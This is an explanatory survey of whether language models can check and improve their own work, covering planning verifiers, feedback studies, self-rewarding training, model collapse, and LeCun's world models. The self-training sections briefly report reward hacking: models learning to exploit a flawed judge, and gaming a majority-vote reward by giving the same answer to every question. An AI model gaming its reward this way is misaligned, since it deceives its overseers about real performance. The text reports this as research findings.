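Valmeekam and colleagues tested two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in the LLM-Modulo loop. They chose hard problems, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, and Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves.

| Task | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with verifier | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
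| Hard Blocksworld | 23.6% | 98.2% | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| Hard graph colouring | 64.0% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| Travel planning | 10.0% | 65.0% | 1.7% | 41.1% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4.0% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The verifier helped both models on every task, often by a large margin. It also raised the cost, because each rejected plan meant another call to the model. For o1-preview, the cost of running 55 Sokoban problems rose from $43 to $203.

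A plan checker doesn't help with problems that have no solution. When the researchers gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A sound checker would reject all 54 plans, but rejecting plans one by one never establishes that no plan exists, so the loop would continue until it ran out of rounds.

These models are now old, and newer ones need less help. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks and graded their plans with a validation tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner in the study. Gemini remained competitive when the tasks used meaningless names. This contradicts the claim that LLMs can't plan, at least for such tasks. But Gemini still failed on 115 of them, and the study didn't measure how well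 models check plans.

### Feedback from tools and users

In CRITIC, a method Gou and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model checks its output with external tools and bases its critique on the results. The model still chooses what to check and interprets the results, so CRITIC relies on the model more than LLM-Modulo does. Stechly and colleagues credit Gou's group with first noticing that self-critique can do worse than sound verification.

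Users can provide information too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions that models wrote with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. On responses with planted faults, the comment raised the rate at which a large model fixed the problem from 86.3% to 95.6%, and a small model's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. On more natural examples, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. The large model could thus find most of the faults by itself, but the test with planted faults doesn't measure how often it would spoil good responses.

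### Why good feedback sometimes fails

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models could improve with nearly ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer, along with a worked solution if there was one, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model had up to ten rounds to get the problem right. The researchers tested Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine tasks and estimated the accuracy each would reach if it used all the feedback.

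Every model levelled off below that target, usually after two to four rounds of rapid improvement. The best models ended 15–25% short on AIME 2024, or roughly five to eight of its 30 problems, and 3–8% short on the GPQA science questions. No model exceeded 20% on multiplication with unfamiliar rules. Another model, whose labels closely matched those of human annotators, labelled the problems that Claude still got wrong on four of the tests. By its labels, 63–100% of these problems involved clear feedback that Claude had failed to use.

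On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Most of them ran at temperature zero, which makes repetition more likely, but gradually raising the temperature barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed helped more. The researchers found no link between this resistance to feedback and the models' confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and could not explain it.

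Feedback written by a language model can be vague or wrong, so Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, replaced it with reports from a program. They gave 19 models writing tasks with precise requirements, such as a paragraph of exactly 120 words that includes certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every requirement the text still violated, including how many words to add or remove. Each model had eight revisions on each of 1,440 tasks.

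Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first drafts didn't explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 76–85% of the time and the others 8–34%.

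In 79–90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced an exact copy of an earlier draft. To test whether the conversation history was causing the repetition, the researchers deleted it for two models that had begun repeating themselves, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest report. The models' chances of writing something new on the next attempt rose by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

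The title's claim holds for most of the 19 models but hardly for the best two. Their near-perfect scores suggest that LLMs' difficulty in using exact feedback isn't permanent, at least when the requirements are as simple as a word count. The study doesn't show whether these two models would use a mathematician's comments on a flawed proof equally well.

### A case from mathematics

Mathematics has some of the best outside checkers, such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI evidently doesn't treat the model's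 own judgement as a substitute for a formal check.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether it is worth proving. The number of verified proofs is also weak evidence of how well the model judges its own work, because Lean would reject the wrong attempts even if only one in a thousand were right. To assess the model's judgement, one would need to know how often Lean rejected a proof that the model had judged to be finished.

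### Who deserves the credit?

One interpretation of such successes is that they depend most on the checker. Stechly and colleagues describe the LLM as mainly a generator of ideas, and their Game of 24 results support this, since GPT-4 produced many right answers that only the verifier could pick out. Another interpretation is that the model deserves the credit, because people rely on outside checks too, and a mathematician still gets credit for a proof that a referee has checked.

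The first reading is incomplete because results also depend on the model. With the same verifier on the same hard Blocksworld problems, o1-preview solved 98.2% and o1-mini solved 10.0%. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that a generator of random strings would be useless even with a perfect checker. The second reading is incomplete too, because people also need their own judgement for the many questions that have no outside checker.

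Training also blurs the line between a model and its checker. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe the training of reasoning models as compiling a verifier's signal into the model's parameters. On this account, even when a reasoning model solves a problem alone, part of its success comes from an outside checker. But the verifier's guarantee of correctness doesn't carry over to the model, so the model can still be wrong.

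LLMs can also write the programs that check their outputs. In the travel-planning version of LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati's group found that LLMs could program the checks for firm requirements and, with light human supervision, list which checks the system needed. Once written, such a program applies the same rules to every itinerary, regardless of the model's own judgment. Whether it counts as a check from outside the model is partly a matter of definition, but its reliability depends on whether the model, or the person supervising it, got the rules right.

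## Can a model improve by training on its own judgements?

Most questions have no outside checker, so researchers have tried having the model grade its own answers. It trains on the answers it scores highly, and the new version repeats the process. If this worked indefinitely, a model could keep improving without answer keys, checking programs or human graders. Critics object that a model trained only on its own answers and grades has nothing new to learn from.

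### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B on its own judgements. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading, filtered for agreement with human rankings. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. For each prompt, Llama wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained Llama to prefer the higher-scoring one. They ran this process twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

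After the model was trained on human examples, GPT-4 preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time. This rose to 15.4% after one round of self-training and 20.4% after two. The model also got better at grading, so the second round had a better judge than the first. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that self-training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

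A higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Model judges tend to favour long answers, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, so some of the gain may come from length. The survey also warns that if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops helping and the model learns to exploit the judge's flaws. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore also has the model grade its own grading. Earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, so *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

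### The generation-verification gap

A round of self-training can help only if the model's grades pick out better answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this directly:

gap = J(answers weighted by the model's own grades) − J(all its answers)

J is the average quality of the answers, here the share that are right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and approves 50 of them, of which 40 are right. Its accuracy is 60% overall and 80% among the approved answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If it had approved answers at random, the gap would be about zero.

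Researchers measure the gap before any training, because training can raise scores for unrelated reasons. When Song and colleagues trained two smaller models on answers the models had approved, accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had also learned to put their answers in the required format.

The researchers took pretrained models from several families, drew 128 answers to each question from each model, and had the model grade each of its own answers once. On two sets of math problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before grading. Small models, such as Llama 2 7B, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method. The table shows results for two Qwen-2 models on other tasks. For the factual questions, it gives the result from the better of two filters.

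| Task | Parameters | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Factual questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Factual questions leave little room for self-improvement, because a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it as correct. Sudoku is easy for a program to check, but the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, couldn't check it. Kambhampati's group argued that checking an answer isn't necessarily easier for an LLM than solving the problem, which fits the smaller model's result but not the larger one's. If the larger model selected answers by its own grades, its accuracy would roughly triple, from 8.8% to 25.8%.

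Gains are usually much smaller than that. In one comparison, three grading methods each improved the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three improved it by 3.7. When Song and colleagues repeated the whole loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The trained models were more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to in many attempts, probably because they had stopped producing some rare right answers that their grading missed.

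### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how such training could work in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested self-correction in 2023.) They call the process sharpening, which means shifting probability towards answers that the model already rates highly. In the simplest case, the rating is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

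A model may not produce its most probable answer, even if it chooses the most likely token at each step. Suppose it starts with A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time it starts with B, which has only one continuation. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces one of the 6% answers starting with A, although the answer starting with B has a probability of 40%. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one can be intractable.

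Training can move the model towards such answers in advance. The target has the form that Blondel and colleagues gave for reinforcement learning, except that the reward r is now the model's own rating:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(y | x)/β)

where p is the original model and β limits how far training moves it. With r = log p and β = 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model answers the pencil problem with 320 60% of the time, 310 30% and 300 10%, the new probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version that recomputes the rating from the latest model in each round. A second round at the same setting would raise 320 to 94%.

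If the model had started with 310 at 60%, the same arithmetic would have made it more confident in the wrong answer. Sharpening therefore helps only if the model tends to rate right answers above wrong ones. In tests on six tasks with seven models, Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers also improved their performance, so a trained model can get part of the benefit of 50 attempts in a single attempt. According to their theory, the original model must give good answers enough probability to appear in the sample, unless training deliberately explores unlikely answers.

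### Does a closed loop add information?

The objection that a closed loop has nothing to learn from rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, Y a model trained on data about it, and Z a second model trained only on the first one's output. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If a model has never seen any evidence of someone's birthday, it can write a thousand guesses, grade them and train on the best without learning the date. Adding randomness doesn't help. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains, random choices add information about X only if they are connected to something that depends on X.

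But mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to use what one knows. By this measure, anyone who has the number 8,633 already has all the information about its prime factors. Most people would still need a few minutes to find that they are 89 and 97. Someone who works them out and memorises them has gained no information in the theorem's sense, but can now answer immediately. Huang, Block and colleagues answer the objection in the same way, saying that self-training creates no knowledge but makes existing knowledge easier to access, so the gain is computational.

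*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure, epiplexity, of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding content that looks random to that observer. By this measure, a fixed computation can create usable information from existing data, which ordinary information theory rules out.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* claims that synthetic data is effective only if some outside signal enters the process, which is more than the inequality implies. The claim is right for birthdays the model doesn't know, but the sharpening experiments improved models' answers without any outside signal. The inequality still sets a limit, because once a model can readily use everything it knows, training without an outside signal can't improve it further.

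### Zenil's limits and model collapse

Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that training a model in a closed loop makes it worse. Researchers had already observed such a decline, called model collapse, in models trained on other models' output. Rare kinds of content disappear first. Zenil tries to prove that collapse is inevitable when the share of fresh real data in training falls towards zero.

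He identifies two ways this can happen. One is a loss of variety. If a word makes up one in 1,000 of the words a model produces, a sample of 1,000 words will miss it 37% of the time. When that happens, a successor that copies the sample exactly will never use the word, and neither will later models. The other is drift, in which each model adds a small random error to those it inherits and nothing corrects the average towards the truth. Neither argument depends on the architecture, so both would apply to an energy-based model trained this way.

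How far a model drifts depends on what happens to old data. Suppose a model estimates average height from 100 real people, and heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its typical error is 1 cm. Each successor then estimates the average from 100 heights that its predecessor generated with the same standard deviation.

| Training data for each successor | Typical error after 100 models |
|---|---|
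| Only the latest generated heights | 10 cm |
| 90% latest generated heights, 10% fresh real ones | 2.3 cm |
| The original real heights and all generated ones so far | 1.3 cm |

In the last case, the hundredth batch is only a hundredth of the data, so it barely moves the average. The error never exceeds about 1.3 cm, even though the share of real heights falls towards zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that actual generative models behave similarly. They deteriorated when generated data replaced the real data, but not when it was added to the real data. Zenil proves that an idealised model converges to the truth if a constant share of its training data is fresh and real. His proof of drift assumes both that this share vanishes and that each model learns nothing from older data.

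His proof also assumes that each model imitates an unselected sample of its predecessor's output, but self-training methods usually discard the answers that the model grades poorly. The data-processing inequality still applies to this selection, but selection can raise accuracy, as it would for the largest Qwen-2 model on Sudoku. Loss of variety isn't always harmful. If a model answers the pencil problem with 320 in 60% of its attempts before training and in all of them afterwards, it has lost all its variety on that problem and is now always right. Zenil's conclusion that intelligence can't grow in a closed loop is therefore too strong, unless intelligence means only information about the world.

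He anticipates the reply that a checker could guide the loop, as the rules of a game do for AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. He exempts systems whose answers can be checked in a formal, executable environment, but says that no perfect checker exists for language or physical reality, and that a model will learn to exploit an imperfect one. This is a serious worry, but the theorems don't prove it, because they cover imitation and not every way of using a fallible checker. In a revised version of the paper, he accepts that a system could select or generate its own training data and test it against independent evidence, and he would then count the selection and testing as part of the learning system.

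Developers also use models' judgements to select human writing for training. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of educational value. Models trained on it scored 12% higher on a broad test of knowledge and 24% higher on a set of science questions than models trained on unfiltered pages. The text still came mostly from people, so Zenil's theorems don't apply.

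### Rewards from votes and confidence

In reinforcement learning, a majority vote among the model's own answers can replace the answer key. TTRL (Zuo et al., 2025) has the model answer each question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one, even if that answer is wrong.

Intuitor, another 2025 method, doesn't compare answers at all. It rewards self-certainty, which is the average over all tokens of

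D(U ‖ p)

where p is the model's distribution over the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, a 50–50 split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The score is the same whether the favoured token is 108 or 98, so the model can raise its reward by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

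Both methods showed encouraging early gains. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who include TTRL's lead author, then compared a range of such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Performance rose and later fell with every method. The timing depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices. They also proved that these rewards all push the model towards answers it already tends to give.

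This example shows why the early gains run out. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 20% of the time, and its most common answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 50%. If training makes it always give its original majority answer, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there. Before training, the model had a 99% chance of answering any one of the 40 harder problems correctly at least once in 20 attempts, but after training it always gets them wrong.

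This explains a plateau but not a fall below the starting point. A model can game a vote by answering "1" to every question, since it would always agree with itself and earn the full reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to interactions between problems, because training on one problem also changes the answers to others. The model didn't collapse when the researchers removed a component shared by the problems' updates, but it did when they put the component back. Collapse was worse with more training problems and when models were less certain to begin with. The paper also identifies an opposite effect, in which sharpening carries over between problems and extra data can stop causing collapse.

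In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, but that models consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. Training on small sets avoided collapse even when the model's initial majority answer to every problem was wrong. They therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small, specialised set of problems. They also suggest using the number of training steps before collapse as a low-compute test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key.

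### Problems that a model sets for itself

A model that writes its own problems doesn't need human questions, but something still has to grade the answers. In R-Zero, one model sets problems and another solves them. The setter is rewarded most when the solver is about 50% confident, which discourages problems that are too easy or too hard. The solver's most common answer to each problem is treated as correct, so it can still train itself towards a mistake that most of its attempts share.

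Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, checks a model's answers by running code. The model might write a short program and then predict its output for a given input, which is checked by running the program. If every attempt gives 98 but the program prints 108, none earns a reward, even though they all agree. The model still chooses what to practise, however, and could get better at small programming puzzles without getting better at much else.

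Running the program is an outside check, even though no person wrote the problem or the answer. The rules of a programming language fit in a manual, but working out what millions of programs do takes a lot of computation, and training can store some of the results in the model. He et al. found preliminary evidence that rewards of this general kind, which rely on tasks that are easier to check than to solve, can keep improving a model without the collapse they saw with rewards based on votes and confidence.

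### Models that work on their successors

Models can also help improve their successors by doing AI research. An agent that tries a new training method and measures the result gets new information from the experiment, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit it to the information it started with. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes the strongest version of this idea, recursive self-improvement, as a closed loop in which models keep building better models and each improvement leads to a larger one.

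Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so the 26% depends partly on the kind of model judgement this section examines. Even if the figure is accurate, Claude's larger share of the work doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one larger.

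An independent test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and ran the experiments themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be especially demanding about questions they have already studied.

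## Can a model trained mostly on text learn how the world works?

Yann LeCun thinks text lacks most of what people know. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that intelligent beings need to be able to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that LLMs either lack these abilities or have only primitive versions of them. His proposed solution is a world model, which would let a machine predict the results of possible actions before choosing one.

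### Counting bytes

LeCun often supports this view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second, the child has received

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds/hour × 2,000,000 bytes/second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his estimate that the public text on the internet also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. So a child gets as much data from four years of looking around as an LLM gets from nearly everything people have published online.

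In 2024, LeCun estimated that the child received about fifty times as much data as the text contained, based on 20 megabytes per second through the eyes and 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) sets out this version, in which two million nerve fibres each carry ten bytes per second. The child's lead is now smaller because the newer estimate assumes one byte per second per fibre, which reduces the lead by a factor of ten, and a larger amount of text.

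Even an exact count wouldn't settle much, because bytes are a poor measure of information. An hour of video of a parked car takes up many millions of bytes but contains almost nothing new after the first second, while the sentence "unsupported objects fall" sums up years of watching. Fridman similarly objected that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that language only roughly describes what people perceive and imagine. For example, people don't need words to picture a water bottle turned on its side.

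According to Le, he also considers redundancy an advantage because self-supervised learning depends on it. The model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which works only if the parts are related. A model could learn nothing from a file of random digits, which can't be compressed because its parts are unrelated. This is a good reply to the complaint that video is repetitive, but it also undermines the original comparison. If learnable structure is what matters, we can't tell much from equal numbers of bytes about whether text or video contains more of it.

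People who are born blind receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and still grow up with general intelligence. One reply in *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, therefore asks that such comparisons include blind and deafblind people, and also count the images that LLMs train on. The example of blind people makes the quantity of visual data look less important than LeCun's calculation suggests, but it doesn't prove that text is enough, because they also learn a great deal by touching, hearing and moving.

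### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Many LLMs now train on images as well as text, and some on audio and video. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun described the usual way to train on video as cutting it into small squares, turning each into something like a word, and having a large model predict the next frames. He said this doesn't work well because too much of what happens next can't be predicted from what the model has seen.

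His example on the podcast was a camera panning around a room. A model might predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. An LLM can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible video frame.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns a piece of video x into a list of numbers, its representation, and does the same for a later piece y. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first and, if the model is for planning, from the action a taken in between. Training reduces the error

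‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

The encoder learns along with the predictor, so it can leave out the carpet's texture, which is hard to predict, and keep the position of the lamp.

The easiest way to reduce this error to zero is for the encoder to give every video the same numbers, but the representation is then useless because it leaves out everything about the video. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways to prevent it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a method called VICReg, which forces each number in the representation to vary across inputs and makes the numbers as independent of one another as possible.

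*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the target, Enc(y), with a second encoder whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training can't directly adjust this second encoder to make the target easier to predict. This works in practice, but researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by LeCun, uses a simpler method. It adds one penalty to the prediction error, weighted by a single adjustable setting. The penalty measures how far the distribution of the representations differs from a bell curve along 1,024 random directions. A collapsed encoder puts every input at the same point, so it incurs a large penalty.

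### A cost module that judges plans

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) makes the world model one of six modules in a larger design. Suppose a robot has to carry a glass to a sink. The perception module estimates where everything is. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, the world model predicts the outcome, and the cost module assigns that outcome a number, which is high if the glass falls. A short-term memory stores the states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. The actor revises its proposal to lower the predicted cost. The robot then makes the first movement, looks again and replans.

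In symbols, the planner starts from the state s₁ and searches for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise

C(s_{H+1}), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

An LLM that reviews its own answer uses the same network that wrote it, and training can change how that network evaluates answers. LeCun's design addresses this problem with an evaluator that training can only partly change. The designers fix one part, the "intrinsic cost", in advance to measure immediate harms such as damage to the robot. A second part, the critic, learns to predict how much intrinsic cost will follow later. Since every module is differentiable, the system can also use the cost to work out how to improve an action, which is more useful than only learning that the action is wrong.

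The design is clear about where judgement happens, but less clear about what would make that judgement good. For the pencil problem, someone would have to supply a cost that is higher for 310 than for 320, which is the same difficulty that energy-based models face. The critic is a trained network and can be mistaken. The cost module scores predicted outcomes, so a plan can score well because the world model predicts its outcome wrongly. Meta AI's 2022 summary listed how to train the critic and the configurator among the open problems.

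### Robots that plan with V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of these ideas on real robots. Assran and colleagues, most of them then at Meta, trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

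A person shows the system a photograph of the goal. For each possible action, the model predicts a representation of the result, and the planner measures its distance from the representation of the photograph. The planner tries 800 random actions, keeps those with the smallest distance, draws new ones near them, and repeats this ten times. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model, which maps images and a goal directly to movements without predicting what those movements will do. The table shows averages over ten trials in each lab.

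| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo learned from more than a million recorded robot movements and V-JEPA 2-AC from 23,000, so this is good evidence that training on ordinary video reduces the need for robot data. But Octo dates from 2024, and much stronger controllers have appeared since.

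A second comparison tested LeCun's claim about pixels by using Cosmos, a model that generates video, as the world model. Planning each movement with Cosmos took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidate actions as V-JEPA 2-AC, and no attempt to pick up and place an object succeeded. At 18 movements per attempt, planning takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. But LeCun's view that generating pixels is hopeless seems too strong, since Maes and colleagues cite several models that successfully simulate games such as Minecraft by doing so.

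The robots had help that their success rates don't reflect. In the picking and placing tasks, a person supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. The system worked towards the first for four movements and then switched to the next, whether or not it had hold of the cup. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In the timed comparison, the system looked only one movement ahead.

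The cost function was also only approximately right. In one test, its lowest value was for moving the arm along the correct line, but only about half the correct distance. Replanning after each movement can make up for such errors over short distances. Assran and colleagues report that prediction errors accumulate over longer ones, so LeCun's complaint about compounding errors in LLMs also applies to his own world models.

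LeCun proposes to remedy this with a hierarchy of JEPAs, in which the upper levels predict further ahead in less detail. For example, someone making crêpes can predict that the batter will go into the pan without predicting each movement of the wrist. The upper level would provide intermediate goals for the lower one, as the photographs did for V-JEPA 2-AC.

Two successors appeared in March 2026. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model's success rate at grasping objects with real robots was 20 percentage points higher than V-JEPA 2-AC's. TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to poor depth perception. LeWorldModel, the model with the bell-curve penalty, has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a world model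 built on a large pretrained vision network. However, its tasks are much simpler, such as pushing a block into position in a two-dimensional simulation.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop world models at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Observer reported in June 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI Labs plans to work on industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, and its first partner is the medical AI company Nabla. It does not appear to have released a model or product yet.

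In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun says that within five years, at best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. He also dismissed the idea that LLMs will get there as "complete BS". By June, according to Observer, he was putting it more mildly, saying that better language models could be one path but a slow one.

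### The octopus

LeCun's argument is mainly about how much text leaves out. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller went further in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), arguing that no amount of text is enough to learn what words mean. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of letters, and what someone intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a model can't learn this relation from text alone because text contains only the forms.

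In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. Small talk goes smoothly. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

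When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, its replies were useless. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This weakens their example more than their argument, because the internet contains plenty of advice about bears and they could choose a stranger emergency.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Another reply is that most writing consists of assertions, many of them true, so patterns in text partly reflect patterns in the world. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied this idea mathematically and proved that assertions are enough to work out which expressions are equivalent in languages where each expression always has the same value. If values depend on context, as they do in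 English, the problem can become impossible to compute.

Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained on form alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that included more than form, such as pictures paired with captions. Few leading models are now trained on form alone, so the argument applies less to them than to GPT-2. The argument also leaves open whether an octopus that doesn't know what words refer to could still learn how those things behave.

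### Looking for a world model inside a language model

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested that possibility in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from randomly played games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the researchers gave the network no information that the tokens stood for squares on a board or that moves flip an opponent's discs. The network still learned to choose legal moves, with an error rate of about 0.01%.

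The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's hidden states. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its hidden states so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

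This is strong evidence that predicting the next token can produce a working model of whatever generates the tokens. Othello is an easy case, though, because its rules never change and the list of moves completely determines the board. Text about a real place, such as a kitchen, always leaves out some details.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a network can predict well even if its model of the world is inaccurate. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks proposed legal turns almost every time and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles.

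Their tests assume that a network with a true map should treat two routes alike if they end at the same junction heading the same way, because exactly the same continuations are then possible. It should also be able to distinguish routes that end at different places. The taxi networks did badly on both tests. Forcing detours at about 1% of turns reduced one network's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%, because it could no longer follow familiar sequences.

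An Othello network trained on random games did well on the same kind of test, while one trained on championship games did badly, presumably because expert games reach only a small part of the positions the rules allow. LLMs may have a similar problem, because people write mostly about the usual course of events. But these experiments don't show that LLMs have incoherent models of streets or anything else, since the street networks were small and were trained only on directions.

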